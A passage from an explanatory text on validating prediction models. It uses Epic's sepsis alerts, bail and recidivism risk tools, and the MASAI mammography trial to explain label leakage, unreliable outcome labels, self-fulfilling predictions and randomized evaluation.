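Epic's model rescores each patient several times an hour, so it may score a patient after sepsis has begun. Researchers discard those later scores because they don't predict the onset. They should also set the alert threshold before seeing the outcomes, since they could otherwise choose the one that makes the model look most accurate.

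The model then scores the new patients, and ideally the testers store the scores without showing them to staff, as Dutta and colleagues did. When doctors do see an alert, some of them may order cultures and antibiotics because of it. Common computerized definitions of sepsis count those orders as evidence of infection, so the alert could help make its own prediction count as correct.

Finally, the researchers check the scores against whether each patient developed sepsis, as judged by a program that searches the records for signs of it. They report discrimination, usually as an AUROC, along with calibration and the *alert burden*, the number of alerts staff must deal with for each real case. At Mass General Brigham, changing only the definition of sepsis moved the AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94.

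### Version 1 in Michigan

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it when University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and found poor calibration and an AUROC of 0.63.

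The researchers counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range. The model produced alerts in 6,971 hospital stays and missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis. The remaining figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

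The alert flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 cases in all, so its positive predictive value was 12%, and staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Sepsis developed in 12% of patients with an alert, compared with 6.6% of all patients in the hospital, so an alert gave staff some information. Its absence was almost uninformative, because 5.4% of patients without an alert also developed sepsis. A nurse who turned to other patients because no alert had appeared therefore had very poor grounds for the decision.

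The researchers also asked what the model added to the work of doctors, who were catching many cases without it. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics promptly, or one such patient for every 38 alerts.

Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the gap between the two AUROCs on how Epic had defined its cases. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought it was of little clinical interest because doctors want help with the sepsis they haven't noticed.

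### Leakage from the doctor's suspicion

Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the score jumps at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 1:00. A validation that includes every score before 1:00 will count the jump as a correct prediction 45 minutes ahead, though the doctor learned nothing from it. Researchers call this *label leakage*, because information about the outcome has leaked into the inputs. The Duke physician suspected this when the Sepsis Watch team kept calling an hour after a doctor had ordered cultures.

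Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of version 1's accuracy depended on such scores. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each hospitalization, they took the highest score before a cutoff time, then moved the cutoff earlier.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
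|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis) counted as a sign of treatment. In 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Without the later scores, about 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients, so an alert did not help identify who had sepsis.

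Leakage may not account for the whole drop, because a chart also contains less information early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model that ignored everything doctors had ordered and used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the comparison is fair, more than half of the drop might have occurred without any leakage. The cause makes little difference to a hospital, since either way version 1 predicted sepsis no better than chance before doctors had acted.

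The figure of 0.47 may slightly understate the model's accuracy. A patient scored for five days has more chances of a high score than one scored for five hours, and the model keeps scoring patients without sepsis until they go home, unless a doctor orders one of the tests or treatments. When Do and colleagues corrected for a similar mismatch in Berlin, the AUROC based on highest scores rose by 0.08. Version 1 may therefore have performed slightly better than chance.

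The University of Michigan's press report *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* misinterprets the AUROC of 0.87 as meaning that the model could "correctly identify a high-risk patient 87% of the time". Durán made much the same mistake about the network that sorted faces. At the hospital's own threshold, the sepsis model flagged 79% of patients with sepsis, and 84% of the patients it flagged didn't have it.

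### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis alert in 2022 and let hospitals tune it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had tuned the alert this way. In each system, the study looked for the threshold at which the alert caught 60% of cases.

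| Health system | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Encounters with sepsis | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 20% |

Version 2 is clearly the better model. Version 1 ran in the background on the same patients, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But most alerts were still false at every site, and the site with the best AUROC didn't have the best positive predictive value, because sepsis was much rarer there. The thresholds also don't transfer between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

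The researchers suspect version 2 is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than those that begin in the hospital. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases started in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Easy comparisons probably also helped at Emory and MetroHealth, where the median encounter lasted only about five hours.

The 60% sensitivity was calculated without some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers excluded people who became septic in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. The alert caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all cases.

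Leakage seems to be a smaller problem than it was. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Staff could see the alerts during this study, so the alerts might have influenced the orders that define sepsis. However, the rate of recorded sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four sites, and staff had already been receiving alerts from version 1.

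Dutta and colleagues, whose silent test avoids that worry, repeated Kamran's analysis. Under the definition of sepsis they had used to train the model, removing scores that came after orders for cultures or antibiotics made no difference. Removing those that came after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Their conclusion that performance did not degrade significantly seems too generous, because lactate was the first sign of treatment in nearly half of Kamran's sepsis cases. They call the model's calibration relatively poor. No threshold gave a positive predictive value above 50%, and one that caught 82% of cases flagged about a fifth of all encounters.

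A hospital that has only read about version 2's results elsewhere can't be sure how well the model will work on its own patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the sepsis model and found an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). That interval describes the average across hospitals, and individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Nearly all of this variation (99.7% by the usual statistic) reflected real differences between sites rather than chance.

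An Epic spokesperson told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that most of the studies in the meta-analysis concerned first-generation models. This objection is fair for sepsis, because all three studies tested version 1. Two of them come from the same Michigan hospital in overlapping years, so Patel and colleagues probably counted many patients twice. For Epic's deterioration index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, the pooled AUROC was 0.79, close to Epic's own figure of 0.80.

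### One patient, many scores

Suppose a patient's score crosses the alert threshold on Monday, falls back by the evening, and crosses it again on Thursday, three hours before she develops sepsis. Her nurses have answered one false alarm and one true one. Most validations work at the *patient level*, counting each patient once, so they would record only a single success.

Tuttle and colleagues scored the same 31,951 hospitalizations in two ways. For the patient-level analysis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and in the entire stay for everyone else. For the prediction-level analysis, they went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC was 0.86 at the patient level and 0.62 at the prediction level. The positive predictive value fell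 from 14.5% to 4%, which raised the number of false alerts for each true one from six to 24.

The patient-level method makes the model look better partly because it discards alarms like Monday's. It also uses information that nobody at the bedside has, since the researchers can find the right eight hours only after they know when sepsis began. And half of the patients without sepsis left within five hours, so the model had little time to be wrong about them.

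The prediction-level figure also depends on choices made by hospitals and researchers. In the four-system study, the AUROC for single predictions was between 0.75 and 0.85 when the researchers looked twelve hours ahead. Those hospitals, unlike Tuttle's, had tuned the model. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay, so the model's score wasn't raised by the fact that most sepsis begins soon after arrival.

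In the four systems, staff would have to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours, but only four to eight to find one who would develop it at some point in the stay. Which figure a hospital needs depends on how it decided at the start to use the alerts. The smaller figures are relevant if staff use the alerts to keep a watchlist, but if a nurse has to stop other work for each alert, her experience will be closer to the larger ones.

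Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. This means fewer alerts, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms muted later alerts that would have been correct.

### What a record without errors can show

Even version 2 of the model missed four in ten sepsis cases at the thresholds above. A hospital may also worry about rarer failures that have not appeared in any validation, such as a score calculated from another patient's blood results. As in the earlier calculation for rare serious errors, after *n* independent cases without such a failure, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. If one such failure occurs in the *n* cases, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

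The bound depends on the number of independent cases. If all 32,642 Michigan encounters were free of errors, it would be about one in 11,000. But half of those patients had 93 or more scores each, for a total of over three million. Treating every score as a separate case would give a bound of less than one in a million, but the calculation would be worthless because two scores from the same chart fifteen minutes apart are almost the same test. Even whole stays are not fully independent, because some patients come back. The 31,951 hospitalizations that Tuttle and colleagues studied involved 25,760 people.

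The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. But a validation study compares scores with recorded sepsis, so a score based on the wrong patient's blood would usually look like an ordinary false alarm or miss.

For missed cases, *n* is the number of patients who had the condition, which can be small even in a large study. Dutta and colleagues' study included 25,534 emergency patients whom triage nurses had rated "less urgent", and 30 of them developed sepsis. Even if the model had caught all 30, its true miss rate in that group could be as high as about 10%. Staff are also least likely to be watching these patients closely.

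## When the recorded outcome is not the outcome that matters

The sepsis validations all compared a model's scores with outcomes recorded in a database. These recorded outcomes are called *labels*. A model learns from labels, and testers later check it against them, normally without questioning the labels themselves. If the labels record something other than what a hospital or court cares about, a model can pass every test and still be a poor guide.

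*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) divides the question of what a test supports into three. *Construct validity* is whether the output measures what people say it measures. *Internal validity*, a term the paper uses more broadly than most researchers do, is whether the evidence supports the claimed relationship in the setting studied, once researchers have ruled out faults such as leakage. *External validity* is whether that support carries over to the setting where the tool will be used. Testing a US sepsis model in Berlin addresses external validity, but it can't reveal a mistake that the American and German records share.

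### What an arrest record measures

Nobody has a list of all the crimes people commit, so developers of court risk tools often use rearrest as the label. As Mukundan and colleagues point out, an arrest record reflects surveillance, detection and record-keeping as well as offending. So a score that agrees with arrest records doesn't by itself show that a person is dangerous.

Suppose that in each of two neighborhoods, 20% of the people released from prison commit an offense within two years. Police patrol the first neighborhood heavily and arrest half of these offenders, but they arrest only a quarter in the second. The rearrest rates are therefore 10% and 5%. A model that predicts these rates is perfectly calibrated for rearrest. But if a judge reads its output as the risk of reoffending, she will think people from the first neighborhood are twice as likely to reoffend as people from the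 second, although they offend equally often. The model will also pass a test on next year's arrests if the patrols stay the same.

We can't find out how many people reoffend by collecting more arrest records. We would see a rearrest rate of 10% if 20% of people offended and police caught half of them, or if 40% offended and police caught a quarter. Mukundan and colleagues argue more generally that when two explanations imply the same observations, more of those observations won't help us decide between them. We need outside evidence, such as a survey about undetected offenses, or an assumption that someone is prepared to defend. A readable model has the same problem. A young man who reads Rudin's three rules still can't tell whether men his age commit more crimes or just get caught more often.

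One response is to choose a stricter label. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* describes models trained on convictions instead of arrests, on the grounds that convictions require a high standard of proof, so the people labeled as reoffenders almost certainly did reoffend. The paper acknowledges that this label misses crimes that go undetected or never lead to a conviction. The stricter label deals with wrongful arrests but does much less about uneven policing, because the police have to catch someone before a court can convict them. If courts convicted 80% of the people arrested in the two neighborhoods, the conviction rates would be 8% and 4%, and the first neighborhood would still look twice as dangerous.

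The other response is to keep the label and narrow the claim. A court could tell a judge what share of similar defendants were rearrested, without calling that the defendant's risk of reoffending. Mukundan and colleagues favor this restraint, and want institutions to set out each claim with its evidence in a document they call a Validity Case. Medicine needs the same restraint where developers have used the cost of a patient's care as the label for her need for care, because less is spent on people with poor access to doctors.

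### One model and three kinds of sepsis

Hospitals define sepsis in several ways, even though it looks like a firmer label than reoffending. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 of Epic's model against three definitions that a computer can apply to medical records, using the same patients each time. For each definition, the table gives the positive predictive value and the median warning time at a threshold that balances sensitivity against specificity.

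| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Research and model development | Reports on hospital quality | Public health surveillance |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| Of these, sent home from the emergency department | 374 | 44 | 6 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Positive predictive value | 11% | 7% | 6% |
| Median warning | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

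Sepsis-3 identifies more than twice as many cases as SEP-1 among the same patients. The definitions also differ on which patients count as having sepsis. Sepsis-3 identified 374 cases among patients who went home from the emergency department, while the Adult Sepsis Event definition identified six, probably because the Adult Sepsis Event definition requires a sustained course of antibiotics.

The model does best on SEP-1 by AUROC and on Sepsis-3 by positive predictive value. Dutta and colleagues conclude that it performs best on Sepsis-3, the definition they trained it on. Part of its advantage there is that Sepsis-3 counts more cases, which raises the positive predictive value of any alert. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Adult Sepsis Event definition also counts more cases than SEP-1, but the model's positive predictive value is slightly lower on it.

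None of the three definitions is simply the correct one. Sepsis-3 was designed to predict which patients with a suspected infection would do badly, not to settle who really had sepsis. Judged against a review of the full medical record, its test for infection catches more true cases than the Adult Sepsis Event definition does, but also more false ones. A hospital that buys the model to improve its official quality figures should look at the SEP-1 column. A nurse wants to know whether a patient will get worse without prompt treatment, which none of the columns shows.

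### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Outcome labels can be accurate but missing for the people who matter most. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) describe cases where earlier human decisions determine whose outcomes we see. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases him. Garg, Balachandar and Pierson note the same problem in medicine, where a doctor decides whom to test for a disease and only those patients have a result.

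Suppose that judges see 1,000 defendants, release 600 and detain 400, and that police rearrest 90 of those released. The rearrest rate among released defendants is 15%. If the judges had released everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 9% (90 in 1,000), if none of the 400 would have been rearrested, to 49% (490 in 1,000), if all of them would have been. Using 15% as the estimate assumes that judges detain people more or less at random.

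The uncertainty is greatest in the top risk group, where the most is at stake. Suppose a model puts 200 of these defendants in that group, and judges release only 40, of whom 16 are rearrested. The observed rate is 40%, and a validation study might report that the model is well calibrated for this group. But if all 200 had been released, the rate could have been anywhere from 8% to 88%.

When an outcome is unknown, developers have to choose a label for it, and their choice affects the model. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, trained models on 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases to predict who would fail to appear in court. Almost everyone whom a judge had refused bail appeared, because the jail brought them. A developer who uses these recorded outcomes as labels trains the model to treat people whom judges considered too risky to release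 as very likely to appear on their own.

Steging and Zbiegień compared this approach with four others. The first was to assume that every detained defendant would have failed to appear, and the second was to leave these defendants out. The third also left them out but gave extra weight to released defendants who resembled them. The fourth gave each detained defendant a label based on the most similar released defendants. Each approach rests on an assumption that the data can't confirm. The choice of approach changed the models' predictions considerably, in some cases more than switching to a different type of model did.

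Ordinary testing couldn't show which approach was right. On defendants whose outcomes were known, all the models scored similarly low, between 9.8 and 11.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. They differed in what they implied about defendants whose outcomes were unknown.

A randomized experiment can also leave some outcomes unobserved. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares a judge's decisions with and without a pretrial risk score. When the judge demanded cash bail, the researchers couldn't observe what the defendant would have done if released on a signature bond, a written promise to return.

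### What lenient judges reveal

Differences in how many people judges release can help narrow the range of possible rearrest rates. Suppose a more lenient judge hears 1,000 cases of the same kind as in the example, releases 900 defendants, and 170 of them are rearrested. If she had released everyone, the rearrest rate would have been between 17% and 27%. If chance decides which judge hears a case, the same range applies to the stricter judges' defendants, narrowing their earlier range of 9% to 49%. Between 80 and 180 of the 400 people those judges detained would therefore have been rearrested if released.

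Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences in leniency among New York City judges to compare them with an algorithm. They drew a training sample from 554,689 bail cases and used the released defendants in it to build a model, again from gradient-boosted trees, to predict who would miss a court date. Under New York law, this is the only risk that judges are supposed to consider at a bail hearing. Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model put in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed a court date.

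That alone doesn't prove the judges wrong, since they may have known the risk and thought jail too harsh. So Kleinberg and colleagues compared the most lenient judges with stricter ones. The most lenient fifth of judges released 83% of defendants. The next fifth jailed an extra 6.6% of all defendants and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. The researchers then simulated jailing the defendants with the highest predicted risk among those the most lenient judges had released. They got the same reduction in missed court dates by jailing only an extra 2.8%.

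This comparison avoids the problem of missing outcomes because it involves hypothetically jailing only defendants whom a judge had released. Their outcomes after release are known, and a defendant in jail doesn't miss his court date. The comparison needs two assumptions, one of which is that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues compared cases from the same courthouse, month and day of the week, and found no systematic link between a judge's leniency and the defendants' recorded characteristics.

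The other assumption is that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at noticing danger signs missing from the data. If they were better, the people they released would be unusually safe, and the algorithm would get credit for the judges' skill. The researchers checked this by training a model only on people released by the most lenient judges and applying it to people released by stricter ones. On average, its predictions matched what happened, which they wouldn't have done if the lenient judges had been better at noticing these signs.

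The study's best-known result depends on a stronger assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that if judges ranked all defendants by predicted risk and jailed the riskiest, they could cut missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without more missed court dates. This policy would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to guess how those people would behave, using the outcomes of released defendants who looked similar in the data. The guess fails if judges were acting on something the data don't contain, such as the researchers' own example of a gang tattoo that a judge can see in court.

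They therefore tried a worst case, in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed a court date if released. The gains fell to roughly 14% fewer missed court dates or 19% fewer people in jail. These smaller gains would still matter in a city that jails thousands of people before trial. However, the simulation also assumes that judges always follow the ranking.

Kleinberg and colleagues' result doesn't carry over to a sentencing case like Loomis's. They chose bail because the law bases that decision on a prediction, whereas a sentence also has to reflect factors such as deterrence, retribution and remorse. They say it would be foolish to infer better sentencing from better predictions of reoffending. Their label was also unusually good, because a court knows who failed to appear without relying on police patrols. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*,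 Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) also used the near-random assignment of judges, to estimate the average risk of pretrial misconduct by race, but whether misconduct is recorded may depend more on policing.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

Treatment can also hide a risk in the recorded outcomes. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues explained why the pneumonia model that London discusses, a neural network, rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients were less likely to die because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. Without that care, asthma makes death from pneumonia more likely.

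Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, 20% of them would die without it, and 10% of other patients die. A model that gives asthma patients a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated, and it will pass validation at any hospital that treats them the same way. But a hospital that uses the model to decide who can safely go home will send asthma patients home, even though they most need to stay.

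Caruana and colleagues concluded that they should use a less accurate model whose workings they could read, so that they could correct the weight it gave to asthma. London thinks this misdiagnoses the problem. In his view, the network correctly estimated what its data could show, which was how likely a patient is to die given the care such patients usually get. A hospital could use that estimate to find patients for whom the usual care isn't enough. The error lies in treating it as the risk of dying without care. That would be wrong for every patient in the data, since all of them had received some treatment.

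London is right about the cause, and his point also counts against Caruana's remedy. Doctors who correct the weight for asthma leave the other weights unchanged, including those for conditions where nobody has noticed that extra care is hiding the danger. But London's own advice, to use a model only for the question that can be answered from its data, depends on someone realizing that this is different from the question they want answered. A doctor looking at a readable model may see that asthma apparently protects people from pneumonia and ask why, which the accuracy figures would not have prompted her to do.

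London also suggests that even a simple model would learn the true danger of asthma if it had detailed records of each patient's treatment. The model could learn this only if some asthma patients did not go to intensive care. If all of them went, the hospital has no record of what happens to asthma patients without it, just as a court that has never released a certain kind of defendant has no record of what such defendants do after release.

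### Predictions that help to make themselves true

Once people act on a model's output, the model affects the outcomes by which they later judge it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical center that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The center builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumor is growing, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumors, but fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center is treating the patients who benefit less from it.

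With invented numbers, the consequences look like this:

| | Patients | Alive after six months with radiotherapy | Alive after six months without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumor | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumor | 100 | 40 | 20 |

When the center treated everyone, 100 of the 200 patients survived. The model predicts a better chance of survival for patients with slow-growing tumors than for the others, and its AUROC on these 200 patients is 0.60. After the center starts using the model, only 80 of 200 survive, which makes 80 × 120 = 9,600 pairs of a survivor and a patient who died. The survivor has the better prediction in 4,800 pairs and the same prediction in 4,000. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or about 0.71. The AUROC has risen even though 20 more patients have died.

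These numbers aren't especially extreme. In simulations for the 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful cases in which the AUROC rose by more than 0.1. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once people use it to decide on treatment, and harmful if some group does worse than under the old policy. A self-fulfilling model can also be beneficial. What a change in the AUROC means depends on what doctors did before and on whom they treat now:

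| Before the model | With the model | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated everyone | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Treated no one | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treated everyone | Treat only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treated no one | Treat only patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The last row is the closest to a sepsis alert. If nurses respond to alerts and early treatment works, some flagged patients won't develop sepsis, and their alerts will count as false alarms. A hospital that monitors only accuracy might then switch off a model that was saving lives. The table covers a simple case in which doctors used to treat all patients or none, the model sorts patients into two groups, and the mix of patients doesn't change. Real hospitals are more complicated, so a change in the AUROC will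 often be harder to interpret there.

A calibration check would have revealed the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumors would survive and only 20% did. But researchers check calibration much less often than the AUROC, and a center that noticed the discrepancy might retrain the model on its new records. The retrained model would predict 20% survival, which would look like an even better reason to withhold treatment.

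van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed the outcome in either group. They conclude that such a model is useless for making decisions. This goes a little too far. If the center had treated only the patients with fast-growing tumors, survival in both groups would have stayed the same and the model would have remained calibrated, but 100 people would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for them.

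In some hospital decisions, acting on a prediction removes nearly all chance of discovering that it was wrong. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss patients in a coma. If a test predicts a poor outcome, doctors may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The prediction is then recorded as correct, whether or not she would have recovered. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that the problem remains even when the prediction was right. A patient who would have died anyway still died because doctors withdrew treatment, so they can't use her death to judge how good the test is.

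*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such a mistake could persist after the facts that once justified it have changed. Suppose a model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure less than a 10% chance of survival, and a hospital therefore stops offering them ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If ECMO later improves enough to save many of these patients, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer uses ECMO on them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced, and looking for patients who received treatment despite a poor prediction. Both steps would help, but the second works only if doctors sometimes go against the model's prediction.

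Courts could have a similar problem. An officer who supervises someone more closely because of a high COMPAS score is likely to catch more of that person's violations.

### Why courts have it harder than radiologists

Radiologists can often check a model's label against stronger evidence. A biopsy can usually show whether a tumor the model labeled is there, and later scans may reveal one it missed. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease with a clinical definition and visible signs on the retina. Researchers compared a model's results with ophthalmologists' judgments of the same photographs. They could get a judgment for every photograph, including those the model had classified as healthy, because doing so didn't require anyone to provide or withhold treatment. The comparison supports the claim that the model detects the disease, but a clinic would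 need further evidence before letting it decide whom to refer.

Medical labels are not always this good. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues point out in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* that specialists often disagree, even in radiology and pathology, and that many developers rely on a single expert's opinion. Sepsis is even harder to label, because no biopsy can show which of the three definitions classified a patient correctly. But doctors can at least measure and reduce this kind of disagreement. Cabitza and colleagues recommend having several experts label each case and using post-mortem diagnoses where they exist.

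A court can't ask five experts to examine whether a man who was never rearrested committed a crime. It also can't observe whether a defendant it kept in jail would have come back for trial. It could learn more by releasing some high-risk defendants at random, but few judges would agree to that, and the victims of any resulting crimes would have good reason to object. Comparing lenient judges with strict ones is a partial substitute, but it can't show what would have happened to defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail. In New York, those judges jailed 17% of their defendants, and nobody knows how many of those people would have come back to court.

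## Trials of decisions made with the aid

Nurses and judges decide how to act on a sepsis alert or a risk score, and validation doesn't measure what they do with it. In the invented group of 1,000 patients, the alert flagged 35 of the 50 who developed sepsis. Suppose the nurses had already noticed 30 of those 35, they act on the alert for three of the other five, and earlier treatment makes a difference to one of those three. A model with an AUROC of 0.85 then helps one patient in 1,000, and staff answer 105 false alerts. If those false alerts delay other patients' care, patients on the ward may do worse overall than they did without the model.

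Most research on medical AI does not test decisions made with the aid. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) searched for studies that gave clinicians a model's output while they could still act on it and compared the results with care without the model. They found nine. They point out that studies of archived records can establish that a signal exists, but not that showing it to doctors changes what they do or how their patients fare.

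### What a randomized trial compares

Researchers can test a tool by comparing patients whose doctors used it with patients whose doctors didn't. Adams and colleagues made roughly this comparison in 2022 for a sepsis alert in five hospitals, and reported fewer deaths among patients whose clinicians had confirmed the alert. But doctors may be more likely to confirm an alert when the symptoms are plain or the shift is well staffed, so the two groups could have differed for reasons unrelated to the alert.

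In a randomized trial, researchers assign the tool at random, so the groups differ in other respects only by luck, and researchers can calculate how large a difference luck would produce. They test the whole arrangement, including the model, its threshold, the person who receives the output and what that person does next. Tarabichi and colleagues, for example, randomized 598 emergency patients with sepsis at one US center. In one group, a machine-learning model raised a flag and the system also notified a pharmacist. These patients got antibiotics in 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5. We can't separate the model's effect from the pharmacist's, but that hardly matters to a hospital that intends to use both.

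Researchers also have to choose whether to randomize individual patients or whole teams of clinicians. If a doctor sees the tool's flags for half her patients, she may start looking for the same signs in the other half, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. Randomizing teams reduces this problem but requires more patients for an equally precise result.

A full evaluation compares three ways of deciding: the person alone, the tool alone, and the person with the tool. Suppose a doctor misjudges 20 scans in 100 and the tool misjudges 15. If the doctor misjudges 17 when using the tool, she does better than she did alone but worse than the tool alone. If she misjudges 12, she does better than either alone. None of the trials described below had a group in which the tool decided alone, so the comparison with the tool alone can only be calculated.

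### Mammograms in Sweden

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with screening in which AI software scored each examination for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious findings for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomized between April 2021 and December 2022.

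The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some of these cancers were missed at the screening, and others grew quickly afterwards. This is a much better label than rearrest, because overlooking a dangerous tumor doesn't prevent it from being found later.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
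|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which aims to show that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. This is a sensible aim when the new method has another advantage, in this case a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. The margin was 20%, so the researchers had to rule out an increase in interval cancers from 1.76 to more than about 2.11 per 1,000. The ratio of the new method's rate to the old one's was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that interval is just below 1.20, so the new method passed.

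Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the press statement on these results, reports "12 per cent fewer interval cancers". This describes the counts correctly, but the confidence interval includes 1, so the results are compatible with anything from a true reduction of 35% to a true increase of 18%. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about two times in five. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but poor evidence that it prevents 12% of interval cancers. The statement also reports 27% fewer cancers of aggressive subtypes, based on 43 cases against 59. Chance alone would produce such a gap more than one time in ten.

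The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031). The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, which matches the 29% increase in detection that Lund University reports. That is about 76 more cancers found, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced within two years. The next screening might have caught some of them at a later stage, in which case the women benefited from earlier detection. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Sensitivity doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it rises with every extra cancer found, whether or not finding it helps the patient.

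These results support the arrangement that the researchers tested, but they don't show what would happen if the same software replaced both radiologists. In the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, the software could also save much less reading.

### A heart test and a dementia marker

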